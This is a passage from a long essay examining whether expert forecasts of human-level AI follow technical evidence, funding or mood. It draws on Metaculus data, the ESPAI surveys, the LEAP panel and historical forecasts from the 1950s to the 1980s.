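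Worry can drift upwards too. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten would be deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers will probably find no sign, which will raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe should expect to become more worried as it approaches. But the example only supports a rise from 8% to 10%, not a leap to 50%.

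### Does Metaculus update too slowly?

The blogger Scott Alexander noticed a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day, and wondered whether the platform's forecasters were slow to absorb news. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by comparing each day's change in the median forecast with the previous day's. If forecasters absorb news slowly, a rise one day should make a rise the next day more likely. Questions like the one about the die shouldn't produce this pattern across a large collection, because a few big jumps offset the many small declines.

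On most questions, a rise in the median forecast tended to be followed by a fall. This is probably noise from questions with few participants, where one odd prediction moves the median until others move it back. Only the questions with the most participants showed any momentum, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 between one day's change and the next day's, and this disappeared over two days.

Metaculus absorbs news much faster than older professional forecasts did. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions went in the same direction in 50 of 51 tests.

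The Metaculus result provides little evidence about mood, however, because comparing one day with the next would not reveal a two-year boom that raised a forecast by a tiny amount each day. Forecasters can also revise too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found that people forecasting geopolitical events changed their probabilities about 20% more than the information they gained justified. According to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the platform was somewhat less accurate on questions where the forecast had moved more, though those questions may have been harder.

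Forecasters can be rational and still make errors that persist for decades. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) simulated perfectly rational forecasters who had to work out from the data how interest rates behave. They could learn so little about the long run from short-term movements that after 70 years they were still far from the truth. Their errors had the same predictable patterns as those of real professionals. AI forecasters also have to learn how progress works while they predict it, so the repeated underestimates that Todd found could come from reasonable starting beliefs that turned out too cautious. But if slow learning can explain decades of error in one direction, the record of errors can't do much to confirm that forecasters follow the evidence.

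### The Metaculus date for AGI in 2022

One large revision resembles the worked example. In April 2022 the Metaculus date for a limited form of AGI dropped by six years, to 2036. To qualify, a single system had to pass four tests, including the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and a complex video game. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, attributed the change to several recent research papers. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* later reported that the date had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year.

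One participant explained that their main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to build one system that handled both language and games. After DeepMind presented Gato, which did both, the participant moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. Gato had removed a specific obstacle in the question, so a large change was reasonable. But the participant also admitted to deferring somewhat to the other forecasters.

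According to Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023), private investment in AI fell by 26.7% in 2022, to $91.9 billion, its first yearly fall in a decade. If forecasters had simply been following investors at the time, their dates should have moved later rather than earlier. This is some of the better evidence that technical results can outweigh the state of funding, although the fall was hardly an AI winter, since investment was still 18 times its 2013 level.

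Other details fit the technical explanation less well. Readers of Leong's post pointed out that the forecast date had been 2032 in August 2020 and had drifted to 2047 by October 2021, while researchers kept publishing evidence that larger models worked better. One reader guessed that people were disappointed not to have seen GPT-4, which would be a technical reason but a weak one for a 15-year shift. The number of forecasters had also grown from 284 to 354 in the month before the April revision, so some of the change may have come from newcomers who forecast earlier dates, perhaps attracted by excitement over the same papers.

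### What the position must show

If forecasts follow technical evidence, revisions should come soon after results that forecasters can name. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists dated revisions, including one forecaster's explanation that they moved their forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of colleagues' argument about test scores. But AI companies announce something almost every week, so anyone can find a result that seems to explain a revision afterwards. The evidence would be more convincing if forecasters wrote down beforehand which results would change their forecasts, and by how much.

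Revisions should also match the strength of the evidence, but people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. AI forecasters with the same habit would revise too much after a minor model release and too little after a real breakthrough. Their revisions would still follow technical news, but in a period of many small announcements they could look a lot like swings of mood.

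Finally, forecasts should not change when share prices move or alarming headlines appear without any technical news. But money also buys computing power, so a lasting loss of investment that forces companies to cancel data centres should make timelines longer. Revenue is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts it in its subtitle beside "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up people's work. Revenue is indirect technical evidence when customers pay more because the models do more for them, but it is mostly evidence of mood when companies buy AI because their rivals have bought it.

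## The case that forecasts depend on the question and on who answers

Published dates for AGI can move even when forecasters haven't changed their minds, though people tend to assume they have. A date also depends on the wording of the question, the people asked and the method of combining their answers, and any of these can move it by years or even decades. If this explanation is right, people who compare forecasts from different years are often comparing answers to different questions, or answers from different groups of people.

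### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared timelines published since 1950, using a collection that the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, had gathered from the literature. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. The predictions came in different formats, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone had given a range. If someone had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

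In 34 of the 95 predictions, AI was 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that a date about 20 years ahead is close enough to make a researcher's work look relevant, but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during their career.

Armstrong's conversion may have created part of the cluster. If he read "within forty years" as a range, he recorded it as a prediction of 20 years, although the writer may have meant something closer to 40. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the collection with 65 predictions. It leaves out duplicates, survey results and predictions that the same person repeated within ten years. The median date was 2030 by Armstrong's method. AI Impacts used another reasonable reading, recording the year by which each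 person had implied that AI was more likely than not, and got a median of 2037.

The collection also allowed a test of the Maes-Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 and named it after the researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. If that were true, a 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would predict AI in about 50 years, and a 60-year-old with the same expectation would predict it in about 20.

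The data don't show that forecasters tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death. Such a tendency would produce a strong negative correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 in the cleaned data, practically zero. Other hopes may influence forecasters' dates, but a wish to live until AI arrives doesn't seem to be an important one.

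### The mistake about experts

AI Impacts discovered that Armstrong and Sotala's most discouraging finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet. Because of that finding, knowing about AI had seemed not to help in forecasting it.

The public data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight entries. It appeared 62 times, the same as the number of experts in the paper, and Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong had probably misread it. The supposed experts therefore included non-experts who had relied on expert opinion, while AI researchers who had given an argument or a model for their date were counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were in both groups.

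Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the predictions in this last group put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of those from AGI researchers. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the corrected analysis suggests that predictions depend a lot on who makes them. The mistaken analysis had suggested that this hardly mattered.

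### Always 20 years away

An old joke holds that human-level AI is always 20 years away. People usually tell it to mock forecasters, but a constant yearly chance of AI also keeps the 50% date equally far away, without any mistake or change of mood. If that chance is q, the distance in years is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − q)

For a yearly chance of 3.4%, n is 20.

This defence is weaker for a forecaster who isn't sure of the yearly chance of AI arriving. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 thinks it equally likely to be 3.4% or 1%. Their 50% date is 35 years away. If AI hasn't arrived by 2010, they should favour the lower rate, because a 50-year wait had a 60% chance of happening at that rate and only an 18% chance at the higher one. The probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 23%, and the 50% date is now 51 years away. Without other information, the forecaster should therefore expect a longer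 wait than they did in 1960. A rational forecaster who keeps saying "20 years" for decades must have seen enough technical progress to offset the long wait.

Forecasters as a group have predicted roughly the same wait for AI regardless of when they made their predictions. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits, and that the correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is a short period for a trend to appear. The six predictions made before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

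### Tasks, occupations and years

Surveys give better evidence about wording, because the organisers can randomly assign different versions of a question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 ESPAI, which 2,778 researchers answered. Those asked when machines could do every task (HLMI) gave a median date of 2047, while those asked when machines could do every occupation (full automation of labour) gave 2116.

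An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close, but they were more than 60 years apart in all three surveys (2016, 2022 and 2023).

Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the two questions differed. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, although both versions told them to consider only what was feasible. If respondents thought the two questions were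 about different events, part of the gap reflects a difference in content, not a framing effect.

Another experiment in the same survey avoids this problem because it asked both groups about the same event. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. When Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers, a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away for the group that gave years and 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities.

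*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also shows the difference in the raw answers. The median answer was 20 years among respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely, but 30% among those asked how likely it was within 20 years. Because respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, the two groups should have been almost equally well informed and excited about AI. Many experts therefore seem to have no settled date in mind and to work one out when they read the question. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

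Round numbers may also help explain why forecasts keep placing AI 20 years away. Among respondents who named years, the median answers for the three probabilities were 5, 20 and 50 years from the day of the survey. If people gave the same round numbers five years later, the predicted dates would also be five years later, even if nobody had reconsidered the question.

Grace and colleagues can't tell which version of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so they give both equal weight. If they dropped the version that asks for probabilities, the published forecast for HLMI would move from 24 years away to 17.

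### Turning many answers into one date

Researchers also have to combine the answers. Grace and colleagues drew a probability curve through each person's three answers, then took the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski tried other kinds of curve, which barely changed the result. Using the median probability instead of the mean changed it more, because opinion was so divided.

Suppose seven out of ten experts give full automation by 2060 a 2% chance, and the other three give it 90%. The mean is about 28% and the median is 2%. Reporting only the mean would make full automation sound like a serious possibility, while reporting only the median would make it sound remote. Although the median matches the view of seven experts and the mean matches nobody's, neither figure alone shows how divided they are.

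Adamczewski took medians and also pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, reasoning that they describe nearly the same event. This analysis gave automation a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the 2047 date for HLMI. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean, so 2073 is another defensible summary of the answers and doesn't show that 2047 was wrong.

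Writers who cite the survey also choose between its dates. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited it and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for HLMI (2047), one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation (2116). The sample is small, but it suggests that readers hear mostly about the earlier date. Mood could affect this choice even if it didn't affect the experts, since a writer in an excited period may find 2047 more believable, or more interesting, than 2116.

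### A 23% chance of what?

A small change of wording also led to an error in a report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and its report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid one. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the panel had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" in 2030.

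An example adapted from titotal's post shows why this matters. Suppose a member gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose it anyway. The average share they should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so the best answer is 36%. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Under squared error, a member who held the same opinion of the panel but answered 23% would have to believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

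Probably few members reasoned like this. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Many others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means. One reader of titotal's post objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included robots that could unload a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less than that had no suitable option.

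The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It also defended the question, because a vote in 2030 will give a definite result for scoring the forecasts, while people may still disagree about how rapid progress has been. The institute said the error didn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that a problem with one question out of 18 didn't discredit the rest. He recommended asking members for their own probability as well as their prediction of the vote. If LEAP does so, comparing the new probability with the old 23% could suggest a large change in opinion that never happened.

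### Who answers

Among the predictions from 2000 onwards that AI Impacts collected, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though the groups had only 13 and 16 people. AGI researchers may know more about the subject, but people who think AGI is near also have more reason to work on it. If a boom draws more AGI researchers into the debate, the typical forecast becomes earlier.

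Public statements also tend to give earlier dates than surveys. AI Impacts compared seven surveys and sets of interviews with public statements by similar kinds of people. About half of the seven gave later dates than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. It puts the typical difference at around a decade. People usually volunteer a prediction when they have something exciting to say, while surveys also reach people who would otherwise have kept quiet. So during a boom, when journalists look for bold predictions, the public may hear earlier dates even if the average researcher's opinion hasn't changed.

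Nationality, or at least where someone studied, seems to matter too. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. But the Forecasting Research Institute found few statistically significant differences between professional groups in LEAP's first three rounds. It compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

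The gap between AI companies and the public is much wider. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's surveys of its own staff and of American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own work.

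The two groups disagreed much less about the present. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults questioned in August 2026 had similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But their experiences of using AI differed. Among adults who used it at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the employees.

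The staff's higher expectations could come from better evidence, including knowledge of unreleased models. They could also come from enthusiasm within the company, or arise because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for jobs there. A single survey can't separate these causes, but it does show that a newspaper could report a change from 39% to 91% when only the people interviewed had changed.

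LEAP's groups also agreed about the near future but disagreed about later years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey that used METR's time horizon at 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of that year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, the experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. Small differences in how fast people expect AI to improve can add up to many years when the target is further away, and AGI is further away than an eight-hour horizon.

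### How large the effects are

The change in ESPAI's median date from one survey to the next provides a scale for comparison.

| Comparison | Difference in the median date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks or all occupations (ESPAI, 2023) | 69 years | Grace and colleagues |
| AGI researchers or other AI researchers, since 2000 | 18 years | AI Impacts |
| Giving probabilities or naming years, for HLMI (ESPAI, 2023) | 17 years | Grace and colleagues |
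| First degree in Asia or elsewhere, for HLMI (ESPAI, 2023) | 11 years | Grace and colleagues |
| Public statements or surveys | About 10 years | AI Impacts |
| HLMI, from the 2016 survey to the 2022 survey | 1 year | Grace and colleagues |
| HLMI, from the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey | 13 years | Grace and colleagues |

Most of the differences in forecasts that come from how the question is worded or who answers it are about as large as the biggest change between surveys, or larger. Someone who compares a survey from one year with a company head's statement from another could easily mistake such a difference for a trend.

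But a large framing effect doesn't explain a change between two surveys that used the same wording. If one version of a question always adds 17 years, it adds them in both surveys and doesn't affect the change. The wording therefore can't account for the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023. Even the respondents who gave probabilities in 2023, and so produced the later date, put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years from both versions together in 2022. The organisers had also invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but found that this had no notable effect on opinion, so the wider invitation can't account for the drop either.

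The same researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the tasks moved later. The apparent size of the change in expert opinion therefore depended on the question, although the HLMI date did move earlier.

### Revisions inside a panel

A panel removes most of these difficulties because the same people answer the same question again. Their answers will still vary a little by chance. Suppose each person's date varies at random with a standard deviation of ten years on each occasion. In a panel of 300, the average would then have a standard deviation of 10/√300 years, or about seven months, and chance would typically change it by about ten months between two rounds. If the average moved by three years, chance would be a poor explanation. The 17-year gap between ESPAI's two versions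 couldn't explain the move either, since nobody would have switched versions.

LEAP's experts and superforecasters updated their timelines in 2026. Where the same people revised their answers to an unchanged question, a change in framing or in who answered cannot explain the revisions. These people must have responded to evidence or mood, or come to understand the question differently.

Even in a panel, people who answer in the same round may have different information. The Forecasting Research Institute was still collecting answers on 8 May 2026, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its time horizon results. Members who answered in April were forecasting from a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success, while those who answered after 8 May could take the new model into account.

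## Did forecasts rise and fall with funding from the 1950s to the 2000s?

Forecasts seem to have followed funding at first, but not in the 1980s. In the 1950s and 1960s, governments funded the new field of AI, and several of its leading researchers predicted human-level machines within a few decades. They became more cautious around the time of the first funding cuts. Much more money arrived in the 1980s, but hardly anyone responded by predicting that human-level AI was coming soon.

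Muehlhauser (2016) studied this history for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He read several histories of AI and tracked down many of the original forecasts, some of which people had long quoted out of context.

| Years | Forecasts of human-level AI | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1965 | Leading researchers name dates around 1980 | Governments fund the new field |
| 1966–1973 | I. J. Good moves his date from 1978 to about 1994; in a 1972 survey, the median choice is 50 years | The United States stops funding machine translation; Britain withdraws support from most universities |
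| 1974–1980 | Very few | Historians disagree about whether total funding fell |
| 1981–1988 | Very few | The AI industry grows from a few million dollars a year to billions |
| 1989–2005 | A close group of futurists publishes new dates | A second AI winter, then a slow recovery |

### The founders' forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for this, but he predicted in the same talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

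In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts this was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon also thought people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or serve two customers in an hour, while a person can process ten invoices or serve one customer. The machine is better at both jobs, but each customer served means 50 fewer invoices processed if the machine does it and only ten fewer if the person does, so it makes sense to have people serve the customers. So Simon could have meant that machines would be able to do every job by 1980, as most people who quote him assume.

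Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 and lived until 2016, so his forecast allowed more than half a century. In 1967 he made a bolder forecast, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The American government had stopped funding machine translation shortly before, but Minsky worked on other problems and may have seen no reason to change his mind.

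The mathematician I. J. Good gave the most precise dates, and he is the only one of the three whose forecasts show a clear revision:

- In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 13 and 30 years. This assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought likely.
- In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.
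- In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century.
- By 1970 he expected that machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's predicted date for AI moved 16 years later, and the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. He seems to have become more pessimistic, although the two targets weren't exactly the same. He revised his forecast before Britain cut its funding in 1973, and Muehlhauser doesn't report Good's reasons.

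The founders also had technical reasons for optimism. Michie (1973) reports in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play as well as a good county player and far better than Samuel himself. Many researchers thought a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Some also expected to learn within a few years how people think. These beliefs were wrong, but researchers could have held them without any encouragement from funders.

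Other experts drew more cautious conclusions from the same early programs. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider himself thought people and computers might work as partners for 10 years or 500 before machines could manage alone. In a long 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods, and Muehlhauser judges his critique largely correct.

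Most early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level machines might arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write about the subject than optimists did. If so, the famous forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

### The "three to eight years" quotation

In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years". This is the best-known forecast of the period, but it may be an invention. Darrach added that Minsky's colleagues thought the forecast somewhat wishful and that many asked for 15 years.

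Minsky denied the quotation at the time in a long rebuttal and later said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot the article was about, said that many other quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computer systems during Darrach's visit and demonstrated nothing.

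In the article, Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's own account is also uncertain. In the 1990s he recalled having agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, so Minsky may have been projecting a later opinion back to 1970. His 1967 statement is more reliable evidence, and "within a generation" is much longer than the three to eight years in the *Life* article. That article is better evidence of how a journalist felt about AI in 1970 than of what experts expected.

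### RAND's forecasting experiment

The earliest systematic attempt to collect expert forecasts of this kind was a Delphi study at RAND. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Gordon and Helmer divided the experts into six panels, on subjects including automation, scientific breakthroughs and the prevention of war, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart.

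The experts first suggested future developments and then estimated how likely each was to happen in different periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each expert gave a development a 50% chance of happening, and took the median of those years. In later rounds they also asked dissenters for their reasons and passed those on to the panel.

The automation panel expected that by 2000 a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. This was a much narrower target than human-level AI, because the machine only had to answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The panel also expected managers in industry and government to make widespread use of automatic decision-making by 1979. The panel on scientific breakthroughs, however, agreed that computers would not become the most significant source of intelligence on Earth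 for decades, if ever. Two years earlier, Good had given 1978 as the date for something similar.

The same panel expected automatic language translators in the first half of the 1970s. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short look back published by RAND, counts translators among the predictions that came true, but they arrived decades late. In 1966, two years after the panel's study, an American government committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific texts.

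The war panel provides an early measurement of how a risk estimate changes, because its members estimated the probability of another major war in June 1963 and again in January 1964. Among those who answered both times, nobody raised their estimate of the chance of war in the next ten years, and the median member cut it by a fifth. Between the two rounds, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which was a good reason to worry less. But relations between the superpowers had become friendlier and the members had seen one another's answers, so the change could also reflect mood or group influence.

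### What researchers expected in 1972

In a February 1973 article in *Nature*, Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, published the first known survey about human-level AI. It took place in 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that nobody knows whether Michie ran the survey himself.

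The question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Michie printed the answers only as a chart. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, printed a table of what appear to be the same results:

| Expected wait | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
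| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

AI Impacts says almost all respondents expected to wait more than 20 years, but this doesn't fit the 27% in the top row.

Muehlhauser places the peak of excitement about AI between 1956 and 1973, so the survey came near the end of that period. Yet Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the respondents' median choice was 50 years, while most later surveys had medians of 30 to 40. She also warns that the survey seems to have offered only about five answers, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have chosen 50. If the people in the middle row expected dates spread evenly between 20 and 50 years away, the median wait would be about 42 years, which gives a date of 2014.

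The answers therefore put human-level AI roughly twice as far away as Good's 1970 forecast put his ultraintelligent machine. No survey from the early 1960s exists, and the average researcher may never have shared the founders' optimism, so comparing the founders' statements with the survey doesn't establish that the field had lost confidence by 1972. In the later data that AI Impacts compared, public statements also tended to give earlier dates than surveys.

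Respondents also rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". So a large minority of specialists already took the risk seriously, while 42% of those surveyed thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away.

### Did disappointment come before the cuts?

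In machine translation, researchers lost confidence before they lost money, the opposite of what we would expect if funding drove expectations. The 1966 committee found that the programs performed poorly, and the government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Michie later called the field "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" and blamed the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject.

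Research on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, seems to have followed the same order. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook Muehlhauser quotes, write that funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing" as a result. The proofs were technical evidence, but they applied only to simple networks, and people drew broader conclusions from them.

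The Mansfield Amendment of 1969, by contrast, made basic AI research harder to fund even though Congress wasn't reacting to any failure in AI. It required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and the rule applied to science in general. The amendment is therefore close to an ideal test of whether funding influences forecasts. If AI researchers had responded by moving their dates later, that would be good evidence that it does. But there is no pair of American surveys from before and after the amendment, and Good, who revised his date at about the right time, was British.

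Britain's research council asked James Lighthill to review AI, and his critical 1973 report became the basis for ending support at all but two universities. American military funding for AI also fell around then, according to some histories. The 1972 survey came before both events, but Michie was already citing Lighthill's report as forthcoming in February 1973, so some British respondents may have known their funding was in danger.

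Researchers at different laboratories also lost confidence at different times. Danny Hillis, who later became a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth". When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, people had discovered that their methods worked in simple demonstrations but not on larger problems. The disappointment at MIT came after the funding cuts, but Hillis attributed it to the research rather than a lack of money.

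AI as a whole may not have had a winter in the 1970s. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes" and argues that the promise of useful applications kept total funding up even though basic research suffered. Most accounts still agree that researchers had become wary of bold predictions by the mid-1970s. If Nilsson is right, they became cautious while total funding was stable or rising, which suggests that they were responding mainly to their results.

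Funding influenced what researchers were willing to say in public. In June 1972, Michie and nine other men from the field and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. They concluded it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, calls this claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to the participants' funding. Their political views about the future also influenced them.

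The intended audience may also have mattered. In 1973 Firschein and colleagues, who had surveyed AI experts about when various AI products would appear, wrote that machines were "still remote" from human-level thought. In 1974 the same four researchers published an article titled *Intelligent machines are on the way* in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. Britain had cut its AI funding in the meantime, so funding can hardly explain the more hopeful title, which may have suited a magazine better.

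### The expert systems boom

Money returned in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow subject. The first commercial success, R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation put together customers' orders for computers. By 1986 it was saving the company about $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and estimated that they saved it $10 million a year.

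Governments also competed with one another. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department began its $1 billion Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

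Forecasts of human-level AI did not increase with this money. In the collection AI Impacts had cleaned, Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of machines' computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's, and none had much to do with expert systems.

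The excitement worried experienced researchers. At the 1984 meeting where they warned of an "AI winter", Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. Minsky and Roger Schank told *Fortune* that the new products relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. Both said that real advances would need new breakthroughs. These experts discouraged enthusiastic investors even though they had a financial interest in encouraging them.

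This is the strongest evidence from the period against the idea that money and mood determine expert timelines. Its main weakness is that it relies on a lack of published forecasts. Nobody surveyed the researchers who published no date, and they may have privately moved their estimates earlier. They also remembered the embarrassment of the 1960s, so they may have kept hopeful forecasts to themselves.

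The boom may have affected forecasts about commercial products instead. Its enthusiasts promised medical programs better than any doctor, and systems that would gather information from many sources and offer advice. Muehlhauser collected only forecasts of human-level AI, so his study can't show whether experts became too optimistic about such products. Excitement about a technology might mostly influence expectations for the products investors are currently funding.

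Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding had been hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If he was right, researchers made their boldest promises when money was short, because they needed to attract more of it. Funding could then have affected forecasts without making the predicted dates earlier in booms and later in slumps.

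### New forecasts during the second winter

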